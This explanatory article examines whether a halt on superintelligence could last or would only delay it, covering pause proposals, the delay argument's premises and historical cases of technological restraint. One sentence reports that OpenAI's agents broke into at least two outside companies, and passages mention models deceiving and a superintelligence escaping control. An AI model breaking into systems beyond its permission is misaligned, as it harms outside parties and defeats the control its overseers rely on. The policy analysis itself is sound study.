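# Can the development of superintelligence be halted, or only delayed?

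## What is meant by halting AI, and what the delay argument says

Halting AI development means stopping work on more capable AI systems while leaving existing ones in use. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and legislators have proposed halts ranging from a six-month pause in training to a permanent ban on superintelligence. A common reply, the delay argument, is that a halt could only postpone superintelligence. Other laboratories would carry on if one stopped, and even if all of them stopped, new ones would start once the work became cheap enough and would build the same systems some years later. Some people conclude that a halt is pointless, and others that it has to be far stricter than the mild measures now proposed.

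### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all such work. People who want to ban superintelligence define it in different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reserves the word for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition well before it met the second. Under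 a bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute matters to anyone drafting a halt because inspectors can measure it. There is no agreed scale for how capable a model is, but training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This is the reason for a compute threshold, a legal limit on how much compute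 a training run may use. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because researchers keep improving algorithms and data. As Scher and colleagues point out, the same amount of compute therefore yields a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time.

The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time and the companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

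Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a spectrum in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At the mundane end, models write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human taking part or understanding what happens. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it does not exist yet. In June 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that it could arrive within two years, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts. Milder forms are already in use. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it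 was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

### Halt, pause, pacing and regulation

A halt stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely. A pause is a stop that its supporters intend to be temporary, ending on a set date or when a condition is met. Pacing slows the improvement of capabilities without stopping it. Ordinary regulation sets rules for how companies build and sell their systems, such as safety tests, reporting duties and liability for harm, without limiting how fast capabilities improve.

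Real proposals do not always fit into one of these categories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, describes a halt that would go beyond an emergency shutdown and lead into a long moratorium. During the moratorium, governments would permit some AI work, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and would permit more as understanding improved. The paper also describes, as a separate option, a short pause in the United States alone, which would take advantage of the fact that most frontier development happens there.

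The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is harder to classify, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Hardin quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are fair. Nobody knows when, or whether, scientists and the public would agree to lift the prohibition, so it counts as a halt for the purposes of the delay argument.

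Regulation can also turn into a pause. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the 2023 debate, calls this a "regulatory pause", in which development stops until a government has made its social and political preparations. One version involves an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems readily and monitor frontier models closely.

"Pacing" became the favoured word inside the companies during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier-wide progress. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that they wanted the option to slow down later; they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of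 safety*, uses the more general term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A society can have this ability without using it.

The main proposals, in order of date, are these:

- 22 March 2023: in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, the signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly.
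- 22 October 2025: the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, whose launch Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it could go ahead safely.
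- September 2026: Amodei called on frontier companies to slow the improvement of their models, in a plan that starts with outside evaluators working inside each company and ends with coordination between governments.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules.

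The delay argument is a stronger objection to some of these proposals than to others. Someone who asks for a six-month pause already accepts that it will end, so saying that it will only delay AI is no objection. The same is true of Amodei's proposal, since he stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The argument is a real objection to the MIRI treaty and the permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill, because their backers want the stop to last.

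Each kind of measure also varies by whom it binds. A unilateral measure binds a single company or country, whatever the others do. OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 after its agents broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Häggström wants the laboratories to go further and stop unilaterally for as long as the danger lasts. A conditional measure continues only if others do the same. Lifland (2026) proposes something similar in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing. An agreed measure is one the parties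 commit to together, so it needs verification, a way for them to check that the others are complying. The 2023 letter called for a measure of this kind, a verifiable pause that included every key actor.

Pacing comes in the same three forms. Anthropic has, on its own, adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Häggström reads him as unwilling to adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will too. Amodei also hopes for joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually for a global arrangement. Through regulation, a country can license AI within its borders, restrict chip exports only to countries that refuse to set up similar rules, or write common standards with other countries.

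### The delay argument, premise by premise

People usually put the delay argument in a sentence or two, often with China in it. Written out in full it has five premises.

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Several companies and states can build it, or soon will be able to.
3. Each of them has strong reasons to build it.
4. No agreement will bind all of them for good.
5. Building it gets cheaper with time.

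Therefore a halt changes the date on which superintelligence arrives, and does not change whether it arrives.

Both sides of this debate accept premise 1. Supporters of a ban rely on it as much as their opponents do, because banning something impossible would be pointless.

Premises 2 and 3 explain why a stop by one party achieves little by itself. Scher and colleagues favour a halt, but their opponents could cite their estimates. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leader can pause for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure depends heavily on the model's inputs, which include a follower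 six months behind and a catch-up time of 12 months. All these estimates measure how long a lead lasts, not the time to superintelligence, since the follower would still have to cover whatever distance remains.

The reasons in premise 3 include ordinary ones, such as profit and military advantage, and race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to go faster because it expects its rivals to. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on both companies and countries. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. If enough developers think as he does, their belief that nobody can stop superintelligence is one of the reasons nobody stops it, and premise 3 would weaken if that belief weakened.

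Premise 4 depends heavily on the words "for good". An agreement might hold for 40 years and the premise would still be true. This makes the premise easy to defend, since few treaties last forever, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. A halt that fails within two years and one that fails within two generations both change "only the date", but a government would treat them very differently. Many who use the argument have the shorter period in mind and need evidence for it. As some evidence, an expert who spoke to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This is a reason to doubt an agreement, but it is one person's judgement.

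Without premise 5, a treaty among the few who can build frontier systems today might be enough indefinitely, but falling costs bring in new actors who have not signed it. The MIRI treaty proposal argues that its plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledges that advances in AI methods could undermine it. It would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

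### From "only a delay" to "not worth attempting"

Even if all five premises are true, a halt could still be worth attempting. Doctors can only postpone death, but few patients conclude that treatment is useless. The conclusion that a halt is not worth attempting requires a sixth premise: that the delay has no value or does more harm than good.

In a second essay on pacing, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His claim that this is infeasible covers premises 2 to 5, and "undesirable" is the sixth premise, for which he gives separate reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

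The claim that delay has no value depends mostly on what people would do with the time. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about making later systems safe. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). The same person can therefore hold the sixth premise at one date and drop it, at least for a slowdown, three years later.

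The claim that delay does harm needs a different kind of evidence. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues mainly that a pause would hamper alignment research, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push research underground or into laxer countries. It adds that even if governments could impose a pause, the result would be a net loss, because the global controls needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The usual reason to expect a sudden jump is overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows fast progress afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose compute keeps growing while it waits, so it passes later milestones faster once it resumes. In this model, a pause raises the overall risk if it begins after month 12.8 and lowers it if it begins earlier. The benefit of an early pause depends on assuming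 that danger rises in proportion to speed. If danger rises more steeply, the faster catch-up could add risk. Overhang may therefore be a good objection to a late pause but a poor one to an early pause, a distinction missing from the short form of the delay argument.

The word "outcome" is also ambiguous in the claim that "a halt changes the date and not the outcome." The claim is true, given the premises, if the outcome is that somebody builds superintelligence, but it is much stronger if the outcome includes what happens to people afterwards. The AI Futures Project accepts the weaker claim and rejects the stronger one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, and that they propose a delay to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes.

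### Who disputes which premise

The main positions for and against a halt divide over different parts of the argument.

| Position | Stand on the premises |
|---|---|
| People will build whatever they can build | Treats premises 1 and 5 as nearly enough for the conclusion |
| Competition rules out a halt | Relies on premises 2, 3 and 4 |
| A pause would do harm | Supplies the sixth premise, sometimes while granting that a pause is achievable |
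| A delay is worth having | Can grant premises 1 to 5; rejects the sixth |
| A halt can be made to last | Rejects premise 4; would use controls on chips and research to contain premises 2 and 5 |
| One company or country should stop first | Rejects premise 3 as a fixed fact, since a stop may change what rivals want |

The case for a lasting halt starts with AI chips. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes governments' task as ensuring that nobody uses them to develop more capable AI. With better verification, governments could allow more harmless uses, so a halt would require giving up less. Verification also responds to premise 4, because parties are more likely to keep an agreement when each can see that the others do. It does not answer premise 5 in the long run, unless restrictions on research keep development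 costs high.

Two of the disputes are about facts. One is whether rivals slow down when someone asks them to, or when someone else slows down first, which is evidence on premises 3 and 4. The other is how quickly the ability to build frontier systems spreads beyond the present leaders, which is evidence on premises 2 and 5. Premise 6 also depends partly on facts about what researchers achieve with extra time, but people who agree on those facts may still disagree about how to weigh a later cure for a disease against a lower chance of catastrophe.

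### A complaint from two sides

People who complain that a measure would "only delay" AI want opposite things. One group opposes a pause and thinks delay is futile. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, has described a camp who argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of some mixture of capitalism, weak regulation and China, so their own company or country should build it first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post of October 2025, summarises his description and rejects it as counterproductive. Tegmark opposes that camp, so its members would be unlikely to describe their view as he does. People who feared extinction from AI had also mostly ignored the option of slowing it down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

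The other group wants a ban and thinks mild measures are too weak. *On the FLI open letter* records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he considered six months woefully insufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* answered the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was not long enough for them to do so. The short duration that reassured people worried about competitors also put Yudkowsky off, and any short pause is likely to meet the same difficulty.

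Häggström compares the world to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone who proposes to drive a little slower when "You need to stop the car!" To show how short the delay would be, he assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate full recursive self-improvement from the point where the company can no longer stop it, a guess he calls optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days, and the total would stay small for any plausible number of generations.

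A similar but less certain objection applies to weak regulation. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that such rules are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own. They might make stronger rules easier to pass later, or they might reduce support for further regulation by letting legislators feel that they have already acted. A supporter of a ban can therefore back or oppose a weak law, depending on which effect seems more likely.

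"Speed bump" is a convenient label for both groups' complaint, because a driver slows for a bump and then drives on to the same place. The phrase has no standard source in the debate over AI pauses. Häggström uses a related image of a car, but not the phrase itself. The label fits the claim that a halt is futile better than the claim that it is harmful, because people who fear overhang expect development to be faster after a halt than before it.

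## The view that what can be built will be built

Some people think a halt would only delay superintelligence because knowledge accumulates, tools improve, and somebody eventually builds anything that is possible and useful. Their argument does not depend on competition from China or between companies. It is a form of technological determinism, the theory that technology follows its own course and human decisions hardly change it. If this theory is right, even a treaty that ended all rivalry over AI would eventually fail, because some curious or ambitious group would take up the work.

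"Inevitable" can mean three things here:

- As a law about technology, it means that whatever is possible and useful gets built, whatever anyone decides.
- As a forecast about politics, it means that people could refrain from building superintelligence but will not, because governments and companies never hold back for long enough.
- As a conditional statement, it means that somebody will build it if enough people keep trying.

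A halt is an attempt to make people stop trying, so the conditional statement can be true without counting against one. The law would rule out a lasting halt, and the forecast would make one very unlikely.

### Simultaneous invention

The oldest evidence that inventions are inevitable is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day, 14 February 1876. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, drew on a list of 148 such cases to argue that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

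Robert K. Merton, another sociologist, went further and called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. Henry Cavendish, for example, died leaving many discoveries that nobody knew of, and other scientists made them again.

Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A halt to AI development that closed laboratories, cut off their funding and made the work illegal would take away much of that attention, and Merton's hypothesis does not predict a discovery without it.

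A list of simultaneous inventions doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before publishing, more than one team had independently worked out the structure in 2.9% of cases. US patent disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of applications.

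Clancy converts these figures into probabilities. If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% to 3%, that chance is 54% to 67% after 20 years. So if a researcher had dropped the idea behind a typical paper, probably nobody else would have made the discovery within 20 years.

Important discoveries are different because scientists compete for those whose value they can see beforehand. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy illustrates important work with a 10% yearly chance of discovery, at which the chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years falls to 12%. In a study excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), Brian Potter gives the similar explanation that important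 problems attract many people, who all work from the same available technologies. Everyone in the field can see the importance of superintelligence, so its development is very unlikely to depend on any one laboratory.

Clancy's formula can also describe a halt. If a halt cut the yearly chance of someone building superintelligence from 10% to 1%, the chance that nobody had built it after 20 years would rise from 12% to 82%, and the average wait would grow from 10 years to 100. Superintelligence would be "inevitable" in both cases, because somebody would eventually build it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for superintelligence, and *p* would probably not stay constant. Clancy notes that a missed discovery may become easier as people fill in the knowledge around it, and falling training costs would also make superintelligence easier to build.

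Evidence from divided scientific communities counts against the stronger idea that everyone makes the same discoveries in the same order. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject each year. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a type of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

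Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence for the conditional statement. It provides little evidence about the political forecast, because the inventors on these lists were mostly free to carry on. For example, no government had tried to prevent the telephone. It also does not establish a law, which would have to hold even when people were determined to stop.

### The technological completion conjecture

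The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the view most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), as the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom's claim is about capabilities, such as being able to cure a given disease, rather than particular machines, and he gives no dates. He also does not think the outcome depends on which research people fund first. If they neglect one route to a capability, they may reach that capability later by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. Under a ban on large AI training runs, for instance, advances in chips, mathematics and brain science would continue, and they might eventually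 let a small group build what only the largest companies can attempt now.

The conjecture's condition covers science and technology as a whole. It would still hold if only AI were halted, so anyone who accepts the conjecture should expect someone to develop superintelligence despite the halt. Governments could make the condition false only by ending research in general, and the halts now proposed are far narrower than that.

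Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be wrong. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent halt on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind. The conjecture is therefore a poor argument that such a halt must fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that no such exception will occur. Bostrom allows that a reader could find the conjecture plausible without believing it strictly true, and could then look for exceptions.

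He also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. The consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. The distinction between having and using a capability matters less for superintelligence than for a bomb, which a government can build and leave in storage. Many people who want a halt fear that a superintelligence could escape control as soon as someone builds it.

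### Determinism as a reason to go ahead

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base their advice on determinism in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has similarly compared ethical disputes over biology to stones in a stream, with research flowing around them. The US limits on federal money for embryonic stem cell research in the 2000s fit his description. Researchers carried on with private and state funds, worked in other countries, and learned to make similar cells without embryos. But those limits restricted one source of money and left the goal legal, whereas a ban on superintelligence would apply however a developer tried to build it.

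Besides simultaneous invention, Barnett and colleagues point to societies that developed apart. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and bureaucracies. They also note that developers quickly build what becomes possible. By their estimate, enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

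They anticipate the obvious counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar price. They regard nuclear weapons as a better test because nothing else matches them, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They conclude that attempts at prevention fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that people may be able to delay such a technology, but they don't want a delay, for the separate reason that full automation would bring medical cures and great wealth.

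Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes both the history and the logic behind this view. The Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they did not use it for transport, although they had goods to move and people to push carts. A useful technology can therefore go unused for a long time. Drago also observes that the claim becomes narrower over the course of the essay he criticizes. At first, technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later only those with decisive advantages are certain to appear. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that anything people declined to build cannot have been decisive.

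This objection is fair if people judge which technologies were decisive only afterwards. If they name them beforehand, the narrower claim can be tested, and AI would be on almost anyone's list. Even Aguirre (2025), who wants to prevent superintelligence, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that companies see a chance at a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output, and that governments privately view AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Supporters of a halt therefore need evidence that people can resist a large incentive, because they cannot get far by arguing that this one is small.

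Oblinger's *Can't Stop* is a forecast about politics. He compares stopping AGI to holding one's breath, which children think they can do for as long as they like. He argues that companies and nations have similarly limited control over their own actions, and can hold back only where little profit or power is at stake. His main evidence is climate change, where decades of warnings have slowed the damage without stopping it. He thinks emissions would stop overnight if everyone knew for certain that the next small rise in carbon dioxide would end all life. He infers that humanity applies extreme pressure only when most people are highly confident of a disaster. AI is far from that point, since researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or even 10% often still favour building AGI.

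The climate comparison is good, but Oblinger's requirement of near-certainty is too strict. Regulators have blocked nuclear plants and medical trials over risks that were far from certain. Rick Korzekwa offers a reason in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Officials are blamed if they approve something that goes badly, but they get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. An AI regulator with the same incentives might block a great deal on weak evidence. Oblinger's step from "very difficult" to "impossible" depends on his expectation, for which he gives no argument, that the remaining work towards AGI will not need large training runs or anything else that is easy to monitor.

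### Eight attempts at restraint

People have tried to prevent the development of weapons, medical techniques and ordinary commercial products. Any rating of how strong the incentives were is a rough judgement.

| Technology | Restraint and period | Incentive to continue | Visibility of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Limits on their spread to more states, by treaty since 1970 | Very strong | High for tests, lower for secret production | Slower spread |
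| Biological weapons | Ban on development and stockpiling, since 1975 | Moderate | Low | Secret continuation in the Soviet Union |
| Human cloning | Bans on cloning a person, since the late 1990s | Weak | Low | Prevention so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Bans and norms against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, mainly since the 2010s | Weak to moderate | Low | One known breach, otherwise prevention so far |
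| Gain-of-function research | US pause on federal funding, 2014–2017 | Moderate, mostly scientific | High for federal grants, low elsewhere | Delay |
| Supersonic airliners | US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, from 1973 to at least 2025 | Weak to moderate | Very high | Prevention over land, limited use at sea |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Worldwide phase-out under a treaty of 1987 | Moderate, and falling as substitutes appeared | High | Near-complete prevention, with some illegal production |
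| Nuclear power | Bans or costly rules in some countries, mostly since the 1970s | Strong for society, weaker for each company | Very high | Prevention in some countries only |

Both sides cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues treat them as a failure of restraint, while Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, calls the evidence mixed. About ten countries have the weapons, far fewer than could build them, and by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. The most powerful nuclear explosion was in 1961. This is a respectable record of slowing a technology's spread, but nobody prevented the first bomb, and a halt on superintelligence would have to prevent the first superintelligent system.

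The biological weapons ban is the most worrying case for anyone drafting an AI treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, after the United States had ended its own offensive programme, and it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. By then a major power had been breaking the treaty for about two decades, in a field where a small site could hide the work.

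No one is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Restraint has held less well for heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One scientist was able to break the norm, but no open race to edit more babies followed.

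Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that any competitive advantage from human cloning would take decades to appear, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning a person became feasible. Much the same is true of gene editing. Both cases are evidence against the claim that people build everything they can, but they are weak evidence about a technology that could bring an advantage within a few years.

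The pause on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or more deadly, was much narrower. It covered federal funding for certain work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and officials lifted it after three years, when they had adopted a new system of review. It worked as a pause, but a temporary stop to one government's funding is weak evidence about whether research can be halted.

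Supersonic airliners are a difficult case to interpret, because the US ban on supersonic flight over land was only one of their problems. Concorde could still cross oceans, and did from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and few airlines wanted it. Companies later became interested in supersonic passenger flight again, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. A restriction can therefore hold for 50 years and still be vulnerable once demand returns.

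The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, comes closest to a worldwide success. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. Monitoring works because the gases mix into the air. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly, scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China and later saw emissions fall. The ban was easier to accept because manufacturers had substitutes that kept refrigerators working. Aguirre hopes for something similar in AI, where powerful but controllable tools would provide most of the benefits without superintelligence. How much this would reduce the incentive to build superintelligence depends on how well such tools could compete with it.

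Nuclear power is the best evidence that rules in one country can slow a technology everywhere. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. According to Korzekwa, safety oversight multiplied US construction costs by ten. Because companies built fewer plants, engineers also learned less about building them cheaply. Heninger adds that countries still building plants use designs from before 1970. This is evidence against the delay argument, which implies that research would move abroad and continue at the same speed. But other countries, including France, kept building plants, and a country that wanted reactors could have them.

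### Less profitable, or easier to detect?

The usual reply to cases like these is that the technologies were less profitable than AI, or that cheating was easier to spot. Sharpe concedes several such differences in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which argues that inevitability is a choice and not a physical law. His five cases are biological weapons, cloning, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 1975 Asilomar conference. At Asilomar, biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, after pausing some of the experiments.

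Sharpe attaches several caveats to his examples. Nuclear testing moved underground after 1963, so the treaty redirected the arms race without ending it. Most of the agreements also date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good period for cooperation. He expects limits on AI to be harder to verify, since the same chips and methods serve harmless and dangerous work, and he thinks the incentives may be much greater. He would rather have countries agree in advance on the warning signs that should trigger a pause than pause all frontier development now. His cases are enough to refute the claim that there is a law of technology, but the caveats make them much weaker evidence against the political forecast.

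AI Impacts, a research group, set out to find harder cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for occasions when someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on other people. The group has studied three in detail:

- Nuclear power. By the estimate in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), some countries forgo billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by resisting it, and accept thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year.
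- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the climate, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values what the world gave up by not using them early against COVID-19 at $1–10 trillion.

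These sums are large enough to show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but they do not settle whether anyone was strongly tempted. Most of the benefit of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine goes to the public, not to the company that supplies it. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about temptation the biggest reason to doubt that his cases involve strong resistance to it. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly pointed out that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Heninger answers that policymakers cannot tell promises about AGI from the hype around other technologies. That was more convincing in 2023 than it is now that AI companies have large revenues.

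The reply about profit is therefore mostly right. Where restraint worked best, the reward was small or slow, a substitute was available, or the reward went largely to people other than the decision-makers. Nuclear weapons are the main example of a large reward that went straight to the decision-maker, and restraint slowed their spread without preventing it.

The reply about detection is weaker. Restraint has largely held for cloning and gene editing too, though they could take place in an ordinary clinic and are harder to detect than a supersonic aircraft or a banned gas. Low visibility undermined restraint in the Soviet programme, where the government also had a military reason to cheat. At present, frontier AI is easier to detect than biological weapons because training it takes so many chips. Heninger adds that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages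 of the chip supply chain. But Korzekwa says a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If training came to need far fewer chips, the Soviet case would become the closer comparison.

No one has sampled these cases fairly. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted, while Barnett and colleagues chose technologies that spread despite resistance, such as encryption software under US controls in the 1990s. Neither selection gives a success rate, for the same reason that a list of simultaneous inventions does not. The spread of encryption also involved copying something that already existed. Heninger thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading, which favours an early halt over a late one. Heninger's reason is that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities and rarely moves elsewhere if regulation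 suppresses it there.

Even limiting superintelligence as successfully as nuclear power was limited might not be enough. Korzekwa points out that most past technologies became more dangerous as people built more of them, so two reactors were about twice as worrying as one. If a single superintelligence could threaten everyone, stopping work in some countries while others continued would not remove the threat.

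Historical cases also provide less evidence about very long halts. Most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years. Longer ones are rare, though Japan retreated from making complex firearms for two centuries, as Kevin Kelly recounts in The Technium. Heninger thinks his cases are useful for judging a pause of 100 years and much less so for one of 1,000. For a halt to last that long, each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping, and he doubts that a police state would do this better than ordinary regulation.

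## The view that competition rules out a halt

Many people who expect a halt to fail accept that humanity could leave superintelligence unbuilt if everybody held back. But they think it is too risky for any developer to stop first, because someone less careful or more hostile would take the lead and build superintelligence anyway, only a little later.

### The case in its holders' terms

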